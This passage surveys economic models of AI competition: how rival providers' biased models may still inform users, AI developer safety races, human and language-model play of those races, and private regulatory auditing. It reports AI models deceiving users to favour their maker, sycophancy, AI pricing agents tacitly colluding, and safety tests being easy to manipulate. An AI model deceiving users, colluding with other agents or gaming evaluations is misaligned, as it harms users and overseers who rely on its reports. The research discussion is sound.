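Each maker prefers its own drug, even when the other is better for the patient. Each maker's value is the patient's value plus 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug, and minus 0.3 when the doctor prescribes the rival's. With weights of one half, these biases cancel, so the average of the makers' values equals the patient's value in every row and *ε* is zero.

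Now suppose the doctor starts out 60% confident that A is better. If only A's maker offers a model, the model can simply recommend A every time. The doctor learns nothing and prescribes A. If only B's maker offers one, the model has to be more subtle, because the doctor leans towards A. It can recommend B whenever B is better and also in two thirds of the cases where A is better. A recommendation of B then leaves the doctor evenly torn, and very slightly less exaggeration would make B the better bet. The average results are:

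| What the doctor hears | A's maker | B's maker | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| "B" too often | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| The truth | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

If both makers offer models, neither deception is stable. When A's model always recommends A, B's maker can raise its payoff from 0.22 to 0.54 by releasing a truthful model. When B's model exaggerates, A's maker can raise its payoff from 0.34 to 0.66 by doing the same. The patient's payoff is the average of the two makers' payoffs, so whenever deception leaves the patient worse off than the truth would, it also leaves at least one maker worse off, and that maker gains by releasing a truthful model.

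The user benefits from competition because each provider expects the other to expose it. If each maker designed its model as though the other didn't exist, the doctor could consult both and still get only 0.52, because A's model would add nothing to B's exaggerations. Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to prove that a second opinion is not enough by itself. A judge who hears two lawyers, each oblivious to the other, gets a payoff of 5/3 when 2 is possible.

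### Three guarantees

The same reasoning gives three theorems, which make different assumptions about how the user behaves. Let *U*\* be the utility the user would get from a single perfectly aligned provider.

Suppose the user consults all the models and makes the best possible use of their answers. If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best, then the user gets at least *U*\* − 2*ε* in every equilibrium. The error *ε* counts twice because the proof replaces the user's utility with the weighted average twice, once for the equilibrium and once for a provider's switch to honesty.

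Another theorem covers a less calculating user, who reports honest estimates in each round of conversation and sometimes picks the wrong action. The probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to exp(*λμ*<sub>*a*</sub>), where *μ*<sub>*a*</sub> is the action's estimated value and *λ* measures how reliably the user picks the best action. The aligned model now only needs to teach the user roughly how good each action is, but the user's information and the models' must be substitutes, meaning that either becomes less useful once the user has the other. The user then gets roughly the best result possible with everyone's information, minus 2*ε*, minus (ln *n*)/*λ* for a choice among *n* actions, and minus an estimation error that shrinks as conversations get longer.

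That error shrinks very slowly. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula guarantees estimates accurate to within 0.1 only after about 600 trillion rounds of conversation. This is a worst-case bound, and real users may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem is more useful as evidence that the result doesn't depend on perfect learning than as a forecast for actual users.

The most practical theorem is about a user who tests every model and then uses only the best one, as a company might before signing a contract. This user also gets at least *U*\* − 2*ε* in every equilibrium, and the theorem requires no assumption about how much a perfectly aligned model could teach. If the user got less, any provider could win them over by offering the ideal model, and the convex hull condition implies that at least one provider would prefer that outcome.

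### Evidence from experiments

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by measuring how closely a weighted combination of models could match a person's judgements. In the ethics test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios after being told to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. The providers were the same model given 100 reworded versions of that instruction. On scenarios not used to fit the weights, the best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider.

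In the film test, the average rating that real viewers gave each film represented the user. The best weighted average of 100 versions of a model had about 71% less error than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. The results were similar when the providers played distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of action films and romances.

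The opinion poll test compared real Americans' answers to survey questions with those of nine separate language models, using 50 randomly chosen people for each of several topics. Weighted combinations of the models matched a person's answers better than any single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

These tests make the condition more believable but don't establish it for any real market. They measured average error, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error for any action and state. They also used models' opinions as a stand-in for providers' goals, but how a company's model answers a poll about gender or climate may have little to do with the company's interest in what its customers buy.

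The researchers also simulated the market in which the user picks one model. Up to six providers each began with the advice that suited them best, and the user chose the provider whose advice was least harmful. A rejected provider could then switch to advice that both it and the user preferred to the current choice, until no provider could gain by switching. The user's result was always at or above the theoretical minimum, and sometimes well above it. Adding a second provider usually improved the result significantly. The version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for the ICML machine-learning conference adds that competition didn't always help when the condition failed. The simulations were very simple, with a handful of possible facts and one message from each provider, so they are more a check on the mathematics than a prediction of how companies behave.

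### Many users and personalised models

Real providers serve many people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and found that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently. A personalised model, such as a chatbot with memory, can follow a separate conversation rule for each user, while an anonymous model, such as one that anyone can download, follows the same rule for everybody.

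With personalised models, every user is nearly as well off in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the providers share. This requires some of the providers, but not all, to have goals that split into separate parts, one for each user. For each user, some weighted combination of these providers' parts about that user must also come close to the user's own goals. With anonymous models, users may learn nothing even when these requirements hold exactly.

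A version of the researchers' counterexample shows why. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 finds the right answer and 0.75 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2 gets 0.25 if user 2 finds the right answer and 0.75 if user 1 does nothing. The users are alike, so an anonymous model that informs one informs both. Each provider therefore gets 0.25 when both users know the answer and 0.75 when neither does, so both providers stay silent.

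Personalisation turns this into a prisoner's dilemma between the providers. Each can now inform only the user it wants to inform, which adds 0.25 to its payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore speak, both users find the answer, and each provider gets 0.25 instead of the 0.75 it would have had if both had stayed silent. The same payoff structure makes developers careless in a race, but here it benefits users.

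Anonymous models can also serve everyone under a stronger condition: each provider's goals must be close to a weighted combination of its users' goals. But if a new user arrives whom a provider would rather keep uninformed, a provider with an anonymous model may stop informing its existing users too. Existing users keep their guarantee if the models are personalised.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on opinion polls, this time treating demographic groups as users. Combinations of more models fitted the groups' answers better, but not equally well for every group. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. Errors were about 30 to 40% larger under the stronger condition.

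Personalisation helps users only when providers compete. A lone provider that talks to each user privately can choose what to hide from each one, and a user who never sees what others are told is unlikely to notice.

### Biases that providers share

A weighted average of providers' goals can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that every provider shares. For example, if some patients would do best with no drug but both drug makers rank that outcome last, every weighted average of the makers' goals also ranks it last, and neither maker gains by mentioning it. Real AI providers may all want to keep people subscribed, and if users reward sycophancy, competition gives every provider a reason to supply it.

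Collina and colleagues offer two reasons to expect the condition to hold. One is opposed commercial interests, as with the drug makers. The other is that developers may all aim at the user's goals and miss in different directions, so that their mistakes average out. If the mistakes are independent and centred on the user's goals, a formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a number of providers that is enough:

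*k* > (ln(2*mn*) − ln *δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *n* is the number of actions, *m* is the number of possible states, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, an alignment error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, *k* is 415. A smaller *k* might be enough with well-chosen weights, but no market has hundreds of independent developers of leading models.

The developers' mistakes don't look independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,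 Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Factual mistakes differ from mistaken goals, but models' opinions show a milder version of the same pattern. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, though less strongly when the models came from different providers. This evidence seriously weakens the hope that mistakes will average out. It has less bearing on cases where providers have opposed commercial interests, in which two providers can be enough to help users.

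### Collusion and few sellers

The theorems assume that each provider chooses its conversation rule alone. If providers could agree to hide something, the user might lose the protection that competition gives. In the drug example, however, no deception can benefit both makers, because the truth gives them the highest combined payoff, 1.20 against 1.04 for either deception. The danger is greater with many users, because providers can then trade concessions across users. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two providers would each gain 0.5 if each agreed to stop informing the user it wants to inform, because both users would then give up.

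Experiments on AI agents that set prices suggest that companies can reach an understanding like this without talking to each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products and told them to maximise long-term profit. Two sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Giving one seller less data about its rival's prices reduced the two-seller markup to 7%, but pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed it.

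Using models from different companies may not prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make. When all four used Gemini, they captured 72%. Across all the mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in single-model markets. Only markets with one seller from each provider were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

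These experiments concern AI agents that price goods every period, not developers deciding how honest their models should be. Developers change their models far less often, and a model's bias is harder for outsiders to observe than a price. This makes it harder for providers to punish a rival for offering a more honest model, so silent collusion over honesty should be harder too. The experiments still show that independent sellers can learn to avoid hurting each other, and that they do so more easily when there are only two or three of them.

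When there are few sellers, there are also fewer different interests to average. In the drug example, if B's maker withdraws its model, the patient's result falls from 0.60 to 0.52, no matter how many other models A's maker releases. The variety of providers' interests therefore matters more than the number of products, and competition doesn't always preserve that variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites theoretical work in which competing AI models drift towards similar content, though stronger competition can counteract this.

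### Users who misjudge the models

The theorem about picking one model assumes that users can judge how much each model would help them across all the problems they will bring to it. Users who judge by how an answer feels will choose differently. The mathematics still applies, but *u* then stands for what users believe is good for them, and competition pushes providers to supply that. In El and Zou's audience experiments, larger gains in appeal came with larger increases in misaligned behaviour in eight of the ten comparisons.

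Users could ask another AI model to judge the advice, but shared errors also make its judgments less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The overrating was often worse for models from the grader's own company. Tests against known answers avoid this problem, but they exist mainly for questions where users least need help telling good advice from bad.

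Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes an unrealistically capable user, who draws correct conclusions from all of the models' output. They also point out that it relies on providers committing to fixed behaviour, which fits models with fixed weights better than agents that remember past sessions and change over time. A provider that could alter its model after the customer signed a contract would have much less reason to keep it honest.

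### Harm to people outside the conversation

Even if every assumption held, the theorems would protect only the user. Suppose drug A is an antibiotic whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Competition would lead the doctor to the best drug for this patient, but nobody's utility would include the harm to future patients. The extension to many users has the same gap. Each user's utility depends on their own action and not on other users' actions, so two users could each get excellent advice on how to exploit the other.

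Competition can make matters worse for outsiders, since the theorems apply equally to a user who wants to commit fraud. If all the providers share a strong preference that the fraud fail, no weighted average of their goals comes close to the fraudster's, so the theorems don't guarantee that competition will help the fraudster. But a single capable provider that is willing to help is enough to change that.

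## Why racing developers cut safety effort

Developers compete to be first as well as to please customers. The first company to reach a major advance may take most of the market, and safety effort slows developers down. Economists have long modelled races for patents and new markets, in which competition can speed up innovation. In models of AI races, a developer can also go faster by accepting a higher risk of disaster.

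### The founding model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several developers racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Much of the later work builds on this model. Each developer has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could progress without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

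A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A developer with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each developer has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. When *μ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so skimping on safety gains a developer little.

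Suppose that nobody knows how capable any developer is, including itself. All *n* developers then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the developer gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival does. The gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
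- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Developers stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more developers join the race, and it rises when ability matters more than recklessness.

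The developers gain nothing by cutting safety, because they all cut by the same amount and the most capable one still wins, as it would have if all had taken full precautions. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1.5, each developer's best choice is a safety level of 0.75. As in the prisoner's dilemma, these choices leave both worse off, with an expected payoff of 0.375 each, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe.

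### Why knowing more can raise the risk

When each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals', a developer with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of developers and *e* is how much each one minds a rival winning. The weakest developers take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

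If developers know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must drop its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader with a narrow advantage therefore has to take large risks to keep it.

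Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 1.5 gives these average risks of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. But when enmity is low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than having each developer know only its own, as in the rows with an enmity of 0.5, so more information doesn't always increase risk.

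Adding developers can lower the risk. Suppose each developer knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and *μ* is 5, which means capability matters a great deal. The risk is then 3% with two developers and 1.3% with five, because only weak developers cut safety here, and the most capable of five is less likely to be weak than the more capable of two.

The result about information concerns knowledge of capability. Knowledge of safety effort can still build trust in a stag hunt, so the result doesn't rule out openness between rivals. It does suggest that developers should disclose as much as possible about their precautions and as little as possible about how close they are to their next advance. That may be hard, because many safety tests measure what a model can do.

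In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research resembled the safest case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their released models on public benchmarks, so the industry has probably moved towards the riskier cases.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and merging projects so that fewer compete. Their model does not include customers, so it omits a drawback of merging. Users who rely on misaligned providers to expose one another would lose some of that protection if the providers merged.

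### The repeated race game

The founding model treats the race as a single decision, but real developers release products along the way, earn money from them, and watch what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes these features in a game with many rounds.

In each round, two developers choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs *c* and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves it forward at a higher speed, *v*. The developers split the round's market benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. If nobody detects unsafe work, a developer's payoffs for one round are:

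| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*v* + 1) − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | *vb*/(*v* + 1) | *b*/2 |

With a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5, these become:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development pays more whatever the rival does. Two unsafe developers get 2 each, while two safe ones get only 1 each, because both pairs split the market equally but the unsafe pair avoids the cost of safety. A single round is therefore what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On these payoffs alone, neither developer would have a reason to want an agreement.

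Developers want a lead because whoever is furthest ahead at the end of the race wins a large prize, or shares it if there is a tie. But a developer that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The chance of disaster is the maximum risk, *r*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer chose unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a version with a prize of 100 and an average length of nine rounds. In their version, only a developer that wins or ties can suffer a disaster. If each developer follows the same policy in every round, its expected total is:

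- both safe: 100/2 + 9 × 1 = **59**
- both unsafe: (1 − *r*) × (100/2 + 9 × 2) = **68(1 − *r*)**
- unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − *r*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = **121.6(1 − *r*)**
- safe against an unsafe rival: 9 × 0.6 = **5.4**

Three levels of risk divide up the possibilities. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 59 is more than 68(1 − *r*), which means a risk above 13.2%. Cutting corners against a safe rival stops paying when 121.6(1 − *r*) falls below 59, at a risk of 51.5%. Cutting corners against an unsafe rival goes on paying until 68(1 − *r*) falls below 5.4, at a risk of 92.1%. The same race is therefore a different game at different levels of risk:

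| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock: both prefer to race |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | 59 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | Safety is always best |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between about 13% and 51%, and a stag hunt when it is between about 52% and 92%. Within the stag hunt, a developer needs less confidence in its rival as the risk rises. At a risk of 60%, it should be safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be. At 90%, 3% confidence is enough, because the developer has little left to gain by racing.

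These calculations assume that a developer is either always safe or always unsafe. This makes safety look more secure than it is, because a developer that would not choose to be unsafe in every round may still gain by being unsafe in one. In a nine-round race with a maximum disaster risk of 90%, a developer that is unsafe once against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. It earns 110.4 if no disaster occurs, and its chance of disaster is one ninth of 90%, or 10%. Its expected payoff is therefore 99.4, compared with 59 for being safe throughout.

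When a rival cuts safety effort, the natural defence is to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safely or unsafely. Always being safe was not an equilibrium at any of the disaster risks they studied (10%, 60% and 90%). At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria had both developers starting unsafely. At 90%, the only equilibrium was for both to start safely and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, a developer that starts safely and then copies stays half a step behind, so it never wins and never faces the disaster.

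### Short races and long ones

Han and colleagues had earlier studied how behaviour spreads when developers copy whichever strategy is earning the most. In their version, an unsafe developer also finishes the race in fewer rounds. They found that how behaviour spreads depends mainly on the length of the race.

In a short race for a huge prize, the outcome depends almost entirely on speed. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if the risk from unsafe work is above 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. But when developers imitate more successful rivals, they tend towards safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If *v* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risk levels between the two, developers drift into unsafe work even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. With five developers instead of two, the upper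 threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and takes the prize.

In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and developers that start safely and then copy their rivals do much better. With the payoffs above and nobody checking for unsafe work, imitation favours this strategy over always working unsafely when the risk is above 25%. However, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage more risk-taking in long races.

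That conclusion depends on measuring social welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the nine-round race at a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers each earn 61.2 instead of 59, a gain of 2.2. Each also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster exceeded 22, less than a quarter of the value of the prize, the expected harm would outweigh the developers' gain. Faster progress might also benefit customers, which the game doesn't count either. Deadlock describes the developers' preferences, and a government that cared about everyone else might reasonably prefer a different outcome.

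### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the nine-round game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played the role of a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between options labelled safe and unsafe, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be last. The prize was worth £2.

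Pairs played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. To measure this appetite, the researchers had participants choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum.

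Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they would race. At 10%, they chose it 64% of the time. But the researchers added this third group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group at 60%. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and the pairing of participants.

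In the riskiest group, a participant who always chose unsafe development and won had a 90% chance of losing everything. Surprisingly, people in this group were no more careful than those facing a 60% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was the rival's last move. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. A rival's safe choice also made a safe reply more likely.

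The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing unsafe development. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. However, among players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

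Even the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a second analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. The researchers hadn't planned to test either pattern, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness, and only tentatively supports the idea that trailing makes them reckless.

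Playing for a £2 prize is also very different from a company board's decision. Executives answer to investors and regulators, have reputations to protect, and can talk to their rivals. None of this applied to the participants. They also had exact figures for the risk, which no developer has.

### How language models play it

In August 2026, the researchers joined a larger team that gave the same game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play against copies of themselves and compared 60 sequences of play from each with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the shares of unsafe choices were:

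| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 and the human participants differed more than their averages show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human sequences fell into all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at a risk of 10% and almost never at 90%, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. The human participants, by contrast, played much the same way at 60% as at 90%.

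A mathematical version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts similarly sharp changes. At its main settings, 99% of choices are unsafe when the risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model closer to the human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour. People seem to respond to risk much less than the model predicts, which is a reason not to rely on danger alone to make developers careful.

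Pham and colleagues told the models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A person's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company that asked a model whether to race might therefore get advice that repeats the company's own attitude to risk.

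The team also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of competitors, although the theory suggests it would. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more competitors.

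It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but unless they are tested the same way, their safe choices could be due to the appeal of the word "safe" as much as to any reasoning about the race.

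*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 stories instead of a repeated game. A language model wrote the stories from entries in a public catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of a standard two-player game. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of fifteen models played both sides, and overall they missed the outcome with the highest combined payoff 39% of the time.

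In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average, but Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. In the stag hunts, the average was 57%. Some models did worse in the stag hunts, which are supposedly easier because distrust is the only reason to defect. GPT-5.2, for example, chose the cooperative outcome in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of the stag hunts.

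How the scenarios were presented also affected the results. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected about 91% of the time. Among the remedies they tried, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points.

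Other remedies sometimes backfired. In games of chicken, where each side wants the other to swerve, letting the players exchange messages raised mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and binding contracts raised them to 38%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight. These tests involved single decisions by models that have since been replaced, so they are better evidence that wording and institutions affect cooperation than of how current models behave.

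### What the race models leave out

In the repeated race game, a disaster ruins only the developer that causes it. An AI catastrophe might also destroy rival developers' businesses, through physical damage, a collapse in public trust or a ban on the technology. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also costs a safe rival some or all of its earnings. In short races this made almost no difference, because a safe developer that has missed the prize has few earnings left to lose. In long races it made unsafe development more common, because a safe developer could still lose its earnings when its rival caused a disaster.

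In the nine-round game, developers don't necessarily become more careful when they share the harm from a disaster. If a disaster at either company wipes out both, and the two risks are independent, two unsafe developers get 68(1 − *r*)² each. They would then do better if both were safe once the risk passes about 7%, instead of 13%. But being unsafe against a safe rival still pays until the risk reaches 51.5%, because there is still only one developer that could cause a disaster. A prisoner's dilemma therefore arises over a wider range of risks. Sharing the harm gives the developers more to gain from an agreement to be safe, without changing each one's incentive to break it.

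In Armstrong's model, a disaster reduces every developer's payoff to zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out. The developers race anyway because losing to a rival also leaves them worse off. Fear of a shared disaster can restrain them when it outweighs their fear of losing, as it does at high risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

How much safety effort a developer cuts depends heavily on how much it would lose by coming second, and simple models can include an unintended assumption about that loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries instead of companies, argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model gives the advantage of winning a separate value, so subordination to a rival can be less bad than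 losing control of the technology. It also makes the countries uncertain whether superintelligence is possible.

The basic race game also treats all developers as equally connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks in which a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions. Networks in which every developer had the same number of competitors made little difference, so the inequality seems to have caused the drop. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. However, their simulations had at least 100 players, while only a handful of companies are racing to build the most capable models, and those companies have the strongest reasons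 to hurry.

In all of these models, safety effort only puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. But some safety effort also makes a product better, as it does for the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, and a developer that makes its coding agent more reliable may gain customers. The race models apply best to precautions that customers don't see, such as tests for rare and catastrophic failures or security against theft of an AI model.

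Finally, the players in these games agree about the size of the risk, but real developers don't. With the payoffs of the nine-round game, a company that puts the risk at 10% thinks racing is best for every developer. One that puts it at 30% wants a binding agreement with penalties, and one that puts it at 60% would be satisfied with good evidence that its rivals are being careful. Three such companies could therefore disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate.

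## Licensed private auditors

Developers in a stag hunt need evidence that their rivals are being careful, and buyers need evidence about qualities they can't see. Outside auditors could provide both, but auditors paid by the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient.

### What a trustworthy signal is worth

Suppose business customers would pay $100 for a subscription to a carefully tested model and $60 for a carelessly tested one, and believe that half of all providers are careful. If they can't tell which is which, they will pay $80 for either. If careful testing adds $20 to the cost of each subscription, careful providers will earn $20 less per subscription than careless ones.

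A careful provider can't fix this by announcing that it is careful, because a careless provider can say the same. Test scores are harder to fake, but a provider that chooses its own tests can pick ones it does well on. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice.

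An independent audit can separate the providers if careless ones usually fail it. Suppose every careful provider passes, along with a share *q* of the careless ones. Customers will pay (100 + 60*q*)/(1 + *q*) dollars to a provider that passes and $60 to one that fails. On average, a careful provider then earns more than a careless one by

40(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*) dollars

If a fifth of careless providers pass the audit, the difference is about $27, which exceeds the $20 cost of care. If four fifths pass, the difference is about $4, and providers again lose money by taking care. Lenient auditing therefore hurts careful providers as well as customers.

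Buyers will pay this premium only for qualities they want, which seldom include protection for strangers. To protect strangers, a government would have to require models to pass an audit before they can be sold.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a way to do this, which they first put forward in 2019. Hadfield, a legal scholar, also co-wrote the paper by Askell and colleagues on cooperation between developers. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

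They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their scheme divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers or as general principles.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
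3. The government requires developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, tests for compliance and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the regulators' results and can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences.

A required outcome can be numerical, as in a Chinese standard for AI services under which models must refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and at most 5% of those they should answer. It can also be a principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence" of accidents involving self-driving cars. In theory, private regulators compete only on cost and convenience, because all of them must achieve the required outcomes to keep their licences.

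Hadfield and Clark also want to attract investment. They cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. If developers had to buy regulatory services, engineers could leave AI companies to start businesses that invent better tests, and investors would have a reason to fund those businesses.

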